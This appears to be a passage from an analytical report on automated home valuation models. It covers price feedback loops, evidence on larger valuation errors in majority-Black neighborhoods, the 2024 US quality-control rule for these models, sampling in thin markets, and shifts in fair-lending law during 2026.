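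Fu and colleagues tested the more serious possibility that errors grow as each distorted price becomes training data for the next estimate, and found in a simulation that the errors faded instead. They simulated 10,000 comparable homes and raised every Zestimate, by an average of 20 percent, in one week. List and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The error shrank because each change in an estimate caused a smaller change in prices, which in turn caused a still smaller change in later estimates. Averaging over many homes also canceled out errors that affected only one of them.

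The recovery might be slower in practice. The simulation let sale prices respond to the Zestimate but not separately to the list price. If sale prices followed list prices as closely as they do in the data, each round of feedback would remove only about a quarter of the error instead of more than half. A thin market also has fewer sales to average, so one distorted price would affect the neighbors' estimates more.

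Fu and colleagues looked for the same recovery in real prices after the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. They compared ZIP codes where homes already on the market at the time sold for unexpectedly high prices, relative to their list prices, with ZIP codes where such homes sold for unexpectedly low prices. The gap disappeared within a few months, which is evidence against self-reinforcing errors. But each ZIP code had few such sales, so some of the original gap was probably due to chance, and that part would have disappeared whether or not the market corrected itself.

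Malik and Manzoor agree that errors on individual homes fade, but they are concerned about how people's confidence in the algorithm grows. In their mathematical model, people rely more on an estimate when the algorithm's reported error is small. This reliance pulls sale prices closer to the estimates, which makes the reported error even smaller. If nobody corrects this, buyers and sellers eventually follow the algorithm completely, and its measured error falls to zero even though prices no longer have any connection to what people would otherwise have paid.

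There is little evidence that this has happened. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average width of its stated price ranges increased from 22.7 to 24.7 percent, while its average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges had been too narrow, but they acknowledge that this does not confirm their model. An effect of 15 percent on prices is also much smaller than complete reliance would produce.

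By influencing prices, automated estimates may even benefit buyers and sellers. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* describes a Pittsburgh study, which estimated that Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.4 percent on average. The gain was slightly larger in poorer neighborhoods, where Zestimates were less accurate but people had been more uncertain about home values. An estimate that helps a seller can therefore still be a poor basis for a loan.

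### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare the model's average error on a random sample of homes, chosen without regard to whether they were for sale, with its average error on a sample of homes about to be listed. Appraisers would inspect and value each home without seeing the model's estimate or knowing which group the home belonged to. If appraisers generally valued homes too high or too low, that bias would affect both groups and cancel out in the comparison. If the differences between estimates and appraisals had a standard deviation of 15 percent, about 900 homes in each group would be enough to measure the gap between the two average errors to within 1.4 percentage points.

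The inspections would also show whether homes for sale differ in condition from unlisted homes with identical records. If they do, a lender could adjust its estimates for unlisted homes or ask borrowers for evidence of condition.

A cheaper test would use sales caused by events that have little to do with the house, such as an employer moving the owner to another city. Those homes should resemble unsold ones more closely than homes whose owners renovated and waited for a good market do. Researchers could compare the sale prices with estimates stored before the owners learned of the move. Both tests would need extra homes from places with few sales, because a random national sample of 900 would contain hardly any remote farmhouses.

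## Whether errors are larger in majority-Black neighborhoods, and why

Most of the evidence about race also comes from tests on sold homes. People who call an AVM racially biased may mean that its estimates are less precise in majority-Black neighborhoods, that they are systematically too low there, or that discrimination has depressed the sale prices themselves. A model can have any one of these problems without the others.

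Suppose two homes in a neighborhood each sell for $200,000. If a model values one at $160,000 and the other at $240,000, it is imprecise but right on average. If it values both at $180,000, it is closer to each price but consistently too low. As the fair-housing advocates pointed out, comparing valuations with sale prices cannot show whether discrimination lowered the prices themselves.

Researchers can measure a model's imprecision by the size of its errors, and undervaluation by whether its estimates tend to fall below sale prices. Errors in majority-Black neighborhoods should be compared with errors for equally cheap homes elsewhere, because shrinkage toward the average raises estimates for cheap homes everywhere. To find out whether the sale prices themselves are depressed, researchers have to set the model aside and test whether similar homes in similar surroundings sell for less where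 more residents are Black, and whether race is the reason.

### Dollars and percentages in three cities

Most of the evidence for larger errors comes from the Urban Institute. Its researchers compared AVM estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC, in work that the trade publications MReport and DS News describe. The errors were larger in majority-Black neighborhoods as a percentage of the sale price, although they were larger in majority-white neighborhoods in dollars. In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) attribute the percentage gap to consistently lower sale prices in majority-Black neighborhoods.

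The same dollar error is a larger share of a lower price. If a model misses $20,000 of needed roof work, the error is 20 percent of the price of a $100,000 home but 6.7 percent of the price of a $300,000 one. Other errors grow with the price. If the typical error were $10,000 plus 5 percent of the price, it would be $15,000 on the cheaper home and $25,000 on the more expensive one, or 15 percent and 8.3 percent of their prices. In the three cities, the researchers likewise found that errors on more expensive homes were larger in dollars but smaller as a percentage of the price.

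The percentage gap still matters to borrowers and lenders. If a lender offers 90 percent of the estimate and the estimate is $20,000 too high, the loan on the $100,000 home is $108,000, more than the home is worth. The loan on the $300,000 home is $288,000, less than the home is worth. But if low prices fully explained the gap, equally cheap homes in white neighborhoods would have equally large errors.

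A later Urban Institute study estimated that, among properties with the same characteristics, errors were 3.5 percentage points larger in majority-Black neighborhoods. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites this estimate in its response to a federal plan on appraisal bias (AEI 2023), but objects that factors missing from the study could plausibly explain the difference.

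The condition of the homes is an obvious possible cause of the larger errors. *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) returned to the question, and the institute's analysis of Atlanta and Memphis added data from Cape Analytics, which assesses property from aerial images. Even after controlling for poorer condition, the gap was as large as 5 points, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024) reported that condition data and more sophisticated machine learning helped to measure the errors and identify their causes, but that errors were still larger in majority-Black neighborhoods.

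All these gaps are in the size of the errors, so they are evidence of imprecision and not of undervaluation.

### Formerly redlined neighborhoods in Atlanta

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighborhoods by how risky it considered mortgage lending there. Its maps showed the lowest grade, Hazardous, in red, and its agents often gave the presence of Black families as a reason for that grade. In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu compared these maps with single-family home sales in Atlanta in 2018. They found that 76.9 percent of the sales in areas once graded Hazardous were in majority-Black neighborhoods, while all the sales in areas graded Best were in majority-white ones.

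AVM errors were 12.5 percent of the sale price in majority-white neighborhoods, 31.1 percent in majority-Black neighborhoods, and 43.1 percent in majority-Black neighborhoods with a history of redlining. Low prices explain only part of this gap. The same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price, but errors were still 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas when sale price and other factors were held constant. On a home that sold for $148,296, that adds $8,453 to the error.

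The same analysis estimated how much redlining and race lower prices, but these estimates are harder to accept. With other factors held constant, Neal and colleagues put prices 49.3 percent lower in redlined areas and 64.2 percent lower in majority-Black neighborhoods. If the two effects multiply, a home in a redlined majority-Black neighborhood would sell for about 18 percent of the price of a similar home elsewhere. A gap that large is probably due in part to differences between the homes that the data did not capture. Those differences could also explain some of the extra 5.7 points of error.

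### What Veros found in its own model

Veros reached the opposite conclusion about VeroVALUE, an AVM it sells to lenders. Bozorgi (2023), its chief executive, sent federal regulators two studies by company economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox.

In a 2022 study, Agrawal and Fox examined homes that sold in December 2021 in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, of which 15 had a Black majority and 18 a white majority. They compared each sale price with VeroVALUE's estimate from immediately before the sale. For each ZIP code, they calculated the median error and the shares of homes that the model undervalued or overvalued by more than 15 percent, then tested whether these measures varied with racial composition.

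The share of undervalued homes was not significantly related to the Black share of the population. Median errors ranged only from 1.7 to 4.0 percent. The Black share had no detectable effect on these errors after controls for the homes' age and size, vacancies and the share of homes that had sold. The estimate rules out a difference of much more than half a percentage point between a ZIP code with no Black residents and one with only Black residents.

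However, the share of homes that the model overvalued by more than 15 percent rises from 5.7 to 7.1 percent as a ZIP code's Black share rises from zero to 50 percent, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Agrawal and Fox call the increase small and do not count it as racial bias, because they were looking for undervaluation in minority neighborhoods and overvaluation in white ones. If homes cost less in the ZIP codes with more Black residents, ordinary shrinkage would produce this pattern.

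Adding the regression lines for overvaluation and undervaluation gives a rough measure of precision. The combined share of homes with errors above 15 percent rises from about 8.5 percent in a ZIP code with no Black residents to about 10.8 percent in an entirely Black one. Agrawal and Fox did not test whether this increase could be due to chance, but it suggests that valuations are slightly less precise in ZIP codes with a larger share of Black residents.

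These results show little sign of systematic undervaluation. Engler and Brown (2023) likewise write in *AI in Property Valuation* that AVMs overvalue homes in communities of color as often as they undervalue them.

Agrawal and Fox (2023) compared VeroVALUE's estimates on either side of four old redlining boundaries in Los Angeles. Within two or three blocks of each boundary, estimates did not differ significantly between the two sides after controls for size and features. This is weak evidence of fairness because VeroVALUE uses comparable sales from a radius around each home. Near a boundary, those sales come from both sides, so the estimates would tend to understate a real drop in price. The study also did not compare the estimates with sale prices, so it did not measure accuracy.

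The four areas are also poor substitutes for redlined Black neighborhoods. According to the 1939 records that Agrawal and Fox reproduce, Black families made up 5 percent of one redlined area, 1 percent of another and none of the other two. One of the two areas with no Black families received its red grade mainly because people feared a nearby dam was unsafe.

Veros again reported no racial bias in a later study of Chicago, Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Veros Says It Study Shows AVM Eliminates Racial Bias*.

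Veros has a commercial interest in these findings. Agrawal and Fox recommend that lenders run an AVM alongside every appraisal to detect possible bias, and GlobeSt quotes Veros promoting its results to lenders as a quality control check. To their credit, Agrawal and Fox published the unfavorable result on overvaluation. But that result is a problem for their recommendation, because if an AVM overvalues more homes in Black neighborhoods, correct appraisals there will more often look too low.

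### How both results could be right

When National Mortgage News asked Agrawal about the conflict with the Urban Institute, she suggested that the two groups had used different models. Differences between their tests may matter as much.

Veros's errors are suspiciously small. Its typical ZIP code had a median error of 2.4 percent, about half what even a perfect model would have under Francke's estimate of transaction noise. VeroVALUE uses listing data, refreshed daily, and Agrawal and Fox took its estimates just before each sale, so the model probably benefited from list prices, as Zillow's does. An agent who sets a list price has usually seen the inside of the home, so the test could hide errors that come from not recording a home's condition. The Atlanta errors, at 12.5 percent even in white neighborhoods, look more like those of a model without list prices.

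VeroVALUE also returns no value, or a low confidence score, when its component models disagree. The Chicago study does not report how often this happened in each ZIP code. If it happened more often in Black neighborhoods, the test left out more of the homes there that are hard to value.

Veros's median errors might also not reflect a difference in how many homes have very large errors. Its 15 percent measures would show such a difference. In Chicago they show only a small one, but it could be larger in Atlanta or Memphis.

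The choice of controls also changes the question. Agrawal and Fox controlled for the share of homes sold. If fewer homes sell in Black neighborhoods and this makes estimates worse, the control removes that part of the gap. This is reasonable for testing whether race has an effect apart from turnover, but a bad estimate affects the borrower whatever the cause.

Few outsiders have tried to resolve the conflict. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) note that researchers still have a limited understanding of how much racial or ethnic bias different machine learning methods show when predicting house prices.

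### Whether the sale prices are too low

Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger published the best-known estimate of depressed prices in *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* (Brookings Institution, 2018). They found that median home values were 55 percent lower in majority-Black census tracts than in white ones. Adjusting for the homes themselves and for neighborhood features such as school test scores, commuting times and nearby stores reduced the gap to 23 percent, or $48,000 per home and $156 billion in total. The researchers considered the result consistent with widespread anti-Black bias but did not claim to know precisely what caused it.

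They later repeated the analysis with newer data. Brookings' *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* puts the gap at 21 to 23 percent and the total at $162 billion. It attributes only 9 to 19 percent of the gap to biased appraisals, so most of the gap would remain without that bias.

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of AEI reproduced the original result, then argued that it did not separate race from income, credit and other aspects of socioeconomic status. Grouping neighborhoods by income reduced their estimate of the gap to 16 percent, and replacing most of the controls reduced it to 9 percent. Perry and Rothwell replied that these lower figures came from leaving out the poorest and richest neighborhoods. When they kept all the neighborhoods and used the same income groups, the gap never fell below 14 percent.

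Peter (2022), in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, then told Congress that adding one variable, the neighborhood's average Equifax credit score, removed the whole gap. Perry and Rothwell did not have the Equifax data and tried other measures. The table shows how the estimated gap changed.

| Researchers | Controls | Price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and Rothwell | Original controls | −23% |
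| Perry and Rothwell | Plus income and education | −22% |
| Perry and Rothwell | Plus ratio of mortgage loans to incomes | −20% |
| Perry and Rothwell | Plus loan ratio and share of borrowers applying alone | −15% to −16% |
| Pinto and Peter | Original controls | −21.8% |
| Pinto and Peter | Plus average credit score | +0.3% |

Perry and Rothwell object that the credit score is proprietary and that nobody outside the company knows whether the formula uses race. Peter answers that a Federal Reserve report found such scores to be race-blind. His argument seems stronger, but a race-blind formula does not establish what a neighborhood's average score represents.

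If low credit scores are associated with disrepair or other drawbacks that buyers notice but the Brookings data omit, controlling for the scores is right. But past discrimination may itself have lowered the scores. Agrawal and Fox cite research that found the 1930s redlining maps reduced later credit scores as well as home values. Low home values can also damage credit, because owners with little equity have less to borrow against when they lose a job. In either case, the control would remove some of the effect Perry and Rothwell were trying to measure. Pinto and Peter's result therefore does not rule out an effect of discrimination on prices, though some of the 23 percent gap may have other causes.

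The credit score result may also not be robust. Perry and Rothwell say that in an earlier version of Pinto and Peter's critique, the same kind of score reduced the gap only to 13 percent.

Pinto and Peter also ask why higher-income Black buyers rarely buy in majority-Black neighborhoods if homes there really sell at a 23 percent discount. One answer is that a discount is less attractive to buyers who expect to resell at the same discount. But they would still get more house for their money, so this only partly answers the question. Pinto and Peter add that prices differ by socioeconomic status even among nearly all-white neighborhoods, which shows that status matters but doesn't rule out an effect of race.

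Perry and Rothwell compared Black neighborhoods with Hispanic ones. Adding controls for income and education reduced the Hispanic price gap from 15 percent to 3 percent, but it reduced the Black gap only from 28 percent to 23 percent. This suggests that socioeconomic status explains much less of the Black gap, although the comparison did not include credit scores.

An experiment they describe provides more direct evidence about buyers. Researchers showed people hypothetical homes and randomly varied the racial makeup of the neighborhood. White buyers were about 60 percent less likely to choose a home in a Black or Hispanic neighborhood, even with crime and school quality held constant. However, the effect on prices is hard to infer from this result. If enough other buyers do not share the aversion, prices may hardly fall. White buyers also avoided Hispanic neighborhoods, yet the remaining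 gap there is small, which suggests that this can happen.

The case that discrimination depresses prices is therefore good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Engler and Brown point out that an AVM that predicted every sale price exactly would still pass the effect on to borrowers. For property tax, however, Smith and colleagues argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would reduce excessive tax bills in majority-Black neighborhoods, even if those prices are not fair.

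### Testing the proposed causes against one another

A shortage of sales can explain some of the imprecision, but probably not most of it. The share of homes sold was the only variable that significantly predicted Veros's median errors. A ZIP code where 12 percent of homes sold in a year would have a median error about half a percentage point lower than one where 2 percent did. Grodzicki and Cannon found that the racial difference in low valuations by appraisers faded where the appraisers had more local information. But under the formula for averaging comparable sales, having one sale instead of an unlimited number raises the typical error by only 41 percent, while Atlanta's errors were two and a half times as large in majority-Black neighborhoods as in majority-white ones. Scarcity alone could produce a difference that large only if the model made up for missing sales by using sales from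 very different places.

Low prices could produce a gap that large. If homes cost 60 percent less and the dollar errors stayed the same, the percentage errors would be two and a half times as large. But some other factor would have to keep the dollar errors from shrinking with the price.

Varied housing with unrecorded differences in condition would have this effect. Suppose half the homes on a street need $60,000 of work, and the records do not show which ones. A model that values them all at the average will miss each by $30,000. That is 10 percent of the average price if homes on the street average $300,000, and 25 percent if they average $120,000. Agrawal and Fox found more variation in construction quality and upkeep in the formerly redlined parts of Los Angeles. Adding condition data from aerial images did not remove the gap in the Urban Institute's work, but such images show roofs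 and yards, not kitchens or wiring, so interior condition could still explain much of the remaining gap.

Forced sales, such as foreclosures, may add to the errors. Peter cites research that attributes about 40 percent of the Black-white gap in housing wealth at retirement to the higher rate of such sales among Black owners. If a home worth $100,000 sells for $80,000 in a forced sale, a correct estimate looks 25 percent too high. More forced sales would make errors larger and overvaluations more common, which is the pattern in Veros's Chicago data. Excluding forced sales from the test avoids this problem.

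Historical discrimination helped to create these causes, so it is not a competing explanation. Where lenders refused mortgages, owners had less money to build, enlarge and repair homes. This could easily have left cheap housing in uneven condition, which is hard to value from records. If so, controlling for price and condition shows how that discrimination affects today's errors but cannot show whether it does.

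More data would help with some of these causes and not others.

| Cause | Would more sales help? | Would better records of each home help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparable sales | Yes | Somewhat |
| Varied housing | Only if the records distinguish the homes | Yes |
| Unrecorded condition | No | Yes |
| Low prices | No | Yes, by reducing the dollar error |
| Forced sales | No | Yes, if the records identify them |
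| Prices depressed by discrimination | No | No |

Extra sales at depressed prices would only help the model predict those prices more exactly.

To separate the causes of imprecision, testers could ask several providers, including Veros and the supplier of the Urban Institute's estimates, to value the same homes in Atlanta, Memphis and Chicago before any were listed. They would count the homes for which each model returned no value, and compare majority-Black neighborhoods with majority-white ones where typical prices were similar. Matching neighborhoods by typical price is better than matching homes by sale price, because a home that happens to sell for a low price looks overvalued in any neighborhood.

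They could then delete sales from the white neighborhoods until both groups had the same number, and retrain the models. If the errors became equal, a shortage of sales would be the main cause. If not, inspectors could record the interior condition of a random sample of homes in both groups. If the gap disappeared once the models had this information, that would suggest missing data on condition had caused it. Otherwise, the gap would need another explanation.

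None of this would show how much discrimination depresses prices. To estimate that, researchers could repeat the experiment with hypothetical homes but ask buyers of all races the most they would pay, then use the answers to estimate sale prices. Inspectors could also visit neighborhoods with similar recorded features but different average credit scores. If the neighborhoods with lower scores had more visible disrepair, Pinto and Peter would have a good reason to control for credit, though past discrimination might still have contributed to the disrepair. If the homes and streets looked the same, controlling for credit would probably hide part of the effect of discrimination.

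## What regulators require lenders to test

American lenders must test the AVMs they use to approve mortgages, but they can largely design the tests themselves. The requirement comes from a rule that six federal agencies published in August 2024 to implement a section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025. Lenders must use random sampling, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy or sample size and does not require them to examine thin markets separately.

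### Which valuations the rule covers

The rule applies to mortgage originators, such as lenders and brokers, and to secondary market issuers, which turn mortgages into securities. It covers AVMs that value a borrower's main home, including a manufactured home that is not attached to land. It also covers AVMs that value homes bought on installment contracts, because the agencies agreed with commenters that people who buy this way are often vulnerable.

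| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Approving a mortgage or changing its terms | Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans |
| Reducing or suspending a home equity credit line | Reviewing an appraisal that is already complete |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | An appraiser's own use of an AVM |
| Valuing homes for a new issue of mortgage securities | Valuing a vacation home |

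When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives an appraisal, that company, not the lender, must test the AVM used in that decision. Commenters had told the agencies that lenders could hardly test these AVMs because the two companies keep their data and test results private.

Agrawal and Fox of Veros recommend running an AVM alongside every appraisal to detect racial bias. Because the rule excludes appraisal reviews, it does not require anyone to test an AVM used only for this purpose. According to the Federal Register notice, some commenters wanted such AVMs covered so that lenders would identify discriminatory valuations. The agencies replied that the appraisal determines the home's value and the review only checks it.

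Some commenters wanted to exclude the cost guides that lenders use for manufactured homes. One argued that these guides give figures for a region rather than an address, and that complying would be nearly impossible. The agencies refused to exempt the guides or to rule on any particular product. A lender must decide whether a guide is a computerized model designed to value a main home. Regional figures are worth testing because they may not reflect local differences, as happened with the national replacement-cost formula in Wales.

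### Five standards and no thresholds

Lenders and issuers must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
2. guard against data manipulation
3. try to avoid conflicts of interest
4. provide for reviews and for tests on random samples
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws

Congress wrote the first four standards, and the agencies added the fifth under their authority to include other appropriate factors. The standards don't set a numerical threshold for "a high level of confidence," so one lender might require a PPE10 of 70 percent and another 90 percent.

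The agencies said they left out numbers because lenders differ in size and risk, and because AVM technology changes so quickly that detailed requirements could soon be out of date. They also said that flexibility keeps costs down and that many lenders already followed supervisory guidance on testing models. Most of the roughly 50 commenters supported this approach.

Price noise is another good reason not to set a single accuracy threshold. A perfect model's PPE10 would be about 85 percent in a market with 7 percent noise, but only about 38 percent in one with 20 percent noise. A national minimum of 70 percent would therefore rule out even a perfect AVM in the noisier market.

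However, the agencies could have required accurate statements of uncertainty without setting a minimum accuracy. A model's forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 20 percent can be correct in the noisier market, and a lender can test it wherever there are enough sales.

One commenter asked for standardized confidence scores and basic statistics on how recent, how close and how similar the underlying data were. Those statistics would have helped lenders recognize a market with few sales before relying on an estimate. The agencies answered that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs. The mortgage industry has since created a common confidence score without a federal mandate. Another commenter wanted a definition of AVMs for consumers that disclosed the models' significant uncertainty, but the agencies said this would depart too far from the statute.

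The nondiscrimination standard drew the strongest objections. Small lenders said they could not inspect a provider's model, lacked staff who could test it and made too few loans for a meaningful sample. One commenter expected community banks to go back to appraisals, which would make rural lending less attractive. Some thought the standard duplicated existing law, and others wanted AVM providers to be responsible for meeting it.

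The agencies replied that lenders already had to obey discrimination law and remained responsible for the companies they hired. Lenders could choose methods that suited their business and get help from providers or outside testers. This reply settled who is responsible, but it did not give small lenders more loans to test or establish what counts as a violation. NAR's *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* reports that the Realtors' association had asked for guidance or legal precedent on which AVM practices might violate the Fair Housing Act.

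### What supervisory guidance adds

An appendix to the 2010 *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines* gives the most specific federal advice on testing AVMs. It says a bank should decide in advance on its sample size, level of geographic analysis, testing frequency, performance measures and range of acceptable results. The bank should also compare actual sale prices with estimates made before the model had access to those prices, and should not rely only on the provider's own validation.

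A bank that followed this advice closely might well discover a problem in a thin market, especially if it analyzed small geographic areas. But the guidelines let the bank choose the size of the area, and a state or metropolitan area could be too large to reveal the problem. One commenter on the AVM rule wanted the agencies to make the guidelines binding. The agencies declined, partly because binding guidelines would be harder to update.

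In 2024, the agencies also pointed lenders to their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covered the validation of bank models in general. Three of the agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version also discusses testing, monitoring and models bought from vendors. But in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, states that it will not criticize a bank for failing to comply. The OCC also says that community banks do not have to validate their models every year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

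The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and an ordinary AVM fits that definition. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it presumably would not cover a system like the group of language models that valued homes in the Welsh tests.

The OCC's list of rescinded documents does not include the 2010 appraisal guidelines, so the advice specific to AVMs remains in place. The AVM rule also remains binding. But the agencies had defended the rule's lack of detail partly by pointing to existing guidance, and banks can now disregard some of that guidance without criticism.

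### What a random sample can miss

Suppose thin markets make up 2 percent of a lender's loans, and the lender tests its AVM on a random sample of 500. The sample will contain about 10 thin-market homes, though chance could easily make it 5 or 15. If 5 of the 10 estimates are within 10 percent of the sale price, the PPE10 is 50 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share p in a sample of n homes is

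1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the measured PPE10 is 50 percent in a sample of 10, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points. The true PPE10 could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, so the lender cannot tell a poor model from a fairly good one.

The overall result looks far more precise, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points. If the PPE10 is 85 percent outside the thin markets, including them lowers it by only 0.7 points, to 84.3 percent, a drop smaller than the margin of error.

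A lender needs a sample of about 96 thin-market homes to reduce the margin of error for those homes to 10 percentage points. If it sampled from all its loans at random, it would need about 4,800 loans to get that many. It could instead sample each segment separately, drawing 96 thin-market homes and 404 others at random.

| Design | Thin-market homes | Margin for their PPE10 | Other homes | Margin for their PPE10 |
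|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 500 | 10 | 31 points | 490 | 3.2 points |
| Segmented sample of 500 | 96 | 10 points | 404 | 3.5 points |
| Random sample of 4,800 | 96 | 10 points | 4,704 | 1.0 point |

For the same number of tests, the segmented sample is three times as precise in thin markets and almost as precise elsewhere. Because it overrepresents thin-market homes, the lender has to reweight the results to get an overall figure. Counting all 500 homes equally would give a PPE10 of about 78 percent instead of 84. Sampling at random within segments is still random sampling, and the agencies let lenders design the sample.

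Segmented sampling works only if the lender has enough loans. A credit union that uses an AVM for 300 loans a year would have about six in thin markets, and would need 16 years to collect 96. By then, both the model and the market would have changed. Small lenders were therefore right that many of them cannot run a meaningful test alone. Some commenters proposed an independent organization to test AVMs for everyone. The agencies agreed that such testers could be useful but did not require lenders to use them.

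Many loans also have no sale price to test against, because the rule covers refinancings and home equity credit lines, in which the home does not change hands. If half of the 10 thin-market loans were refinancings, only five homes would have a sale price. The lender would have to test the model on other homes that had sold, which may differ from its borrowers' homes. The estimates would also have to predate the listings, as in a strict blind test.

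### What nondiscrimination requires in December 2026

The fifth standard refers to "applicable" laws, so its requirements change when those laws do. The Fair Housing Act covers home sales, mortgages and appraisals, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of lending. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which includes judging collateral by a different standard because of the borrower's or neighbors' race. The current dispute is over disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects.

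Suppose an AVM returns no value for 30 percent of homes in Black neighborhoods and 10 percent elsewhere, because fewer homes have sold in the Black neighborhoods. Applicants in those neighborhoods then wait for an appraisal more often. In a disparate-impact case, the lender could defend its policy by showing that rejecting uncertain estimates serves a legitimate purpose. The challenger could still win by showing that another practice, such as using a different but equally accurate AVM, would serve that purpose as well with a smaller gap between neighborhoods.

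The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed this kind of claim from its credit regulation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau published the change on April 22, 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it. The change took effect on July 21.

According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau argues that the credit statute does not mention disparate impact or contain the wording about effects found in other laws that allow such claims. The earlier regulation relied on the statute's legislative history instead. Opponents answer in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted these claims for 50 years. The bureau's textual argument is serious, but its opponents can fairly ask why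 Congress left the regulation alone for so long if it was wrong.

Courts may decide whether the change stands. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development corporations sued to overturn it, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that it was the second such suit.

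In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. HUD first issued the rules in 2013 to set out what each side in a case must prove (HUD, 2026). It now says that courts should interpret the law, and that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. The ACLU (2026) replied that the proposal had no valid legal justification. In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups urged HUD to keep the rules. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule.

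HUD cannot abolish disparate-impact claims. As NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Without HUD's rules, courts would have to work out the details themselves, and a lender might face different tests in different places.

The strongest argument for applying disparate impact to AVMs is that a model has no intent. A lender may choose a model for ordinary business reasons and never learn that it works badly in some neighborhoods, so an investigator who looks only for deliberate discrimination would probably find nothing. The best argument against it is that unequal results can come from a home's condition, its price or a shortage of sales, as studies of errors in majority-Black neighborhoods suggest, and a lender should not have to answer for all of these. But the law has never treated a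 difference in results as enough by itself, since a lender can still justify the practice.

In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

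Mortgage lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing and lending. State attorneys general also help enforce the AVM rule. A lender that tests only for deliberate discrimination might therefore satisfy a federal examiner but still lose a lawsuit.

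One published federal case on valuation bias concerns an appraisal and gives little indication of how regulators would judge a lender's AVM tests. *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* (Martinez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department and Rocket, a large mortgage lender, were willing to discuss settling the complaint, which involved a Black homeowner. The AVM rule had been in effect for only 14 months by December 2026, so enforcement has had little time to clarify its standards.

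### How the European criteria differ

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the European Union, is more specific about the data a model uses. Its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) set criteria for the "advanced statistical models" that banks use to value property.

| Subject | US rule | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A high level of confidence | Regular tests against actual sale prices |
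| Location | Left to the lender | Detailed enough for the property, such as by postcode |
| Training data | Protection against manipulation | A large enough, representative sample of sales, with current data of high quality |
| Uncertainty | Left to the lender | Bank policies must take it into account |
| Numerical thresholds | None | None |

The guidelines also make banks responsible for how well their models perform, while a valuer who uses a model remains responsible for the valuation. A European bank should therefore check whether its model has enough suitable sales data, which the American standards do not directly address.

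A representative sample can contain very few unusual homes. If remote farmhouses make up 0.1 percent of homes, a representative sample of 10,000 sales contains about 10 farmhouse sales. The sample as a whole meets the criterion, but the model has little data for learning farmhouse prices. The requirement for detailed location data does not solve this, because a model can use postcodes even if the sample has no sales in some of them.

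The criterion on uncertainty is similarly loose. A bank could meet it by lending less when the model reports a high FSD, without checking whether the reported figures are accurate in each area. Hungary goes further by requiring a minimum number of recent local sales and limiting their price spread. These rules may exclude some homes that a model could value well, but they show that a regulator can define a thin market in numbers.

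### Whether these tests would detect local overconfidence

Testing PPE10 in every segment would show where a model is inaccurate, but not whether its reported uncertainty is too low. A lender should expect a PPE10 of 38 percent if the model reports an FSD of 20 percent and errors follow a bell curve, but the same PPE10 is a serious warning if the model reports an FSD of 8 percent. To detect overconfidence, the lender has to compare the errors with the model's reported uncertainty for the same homes.

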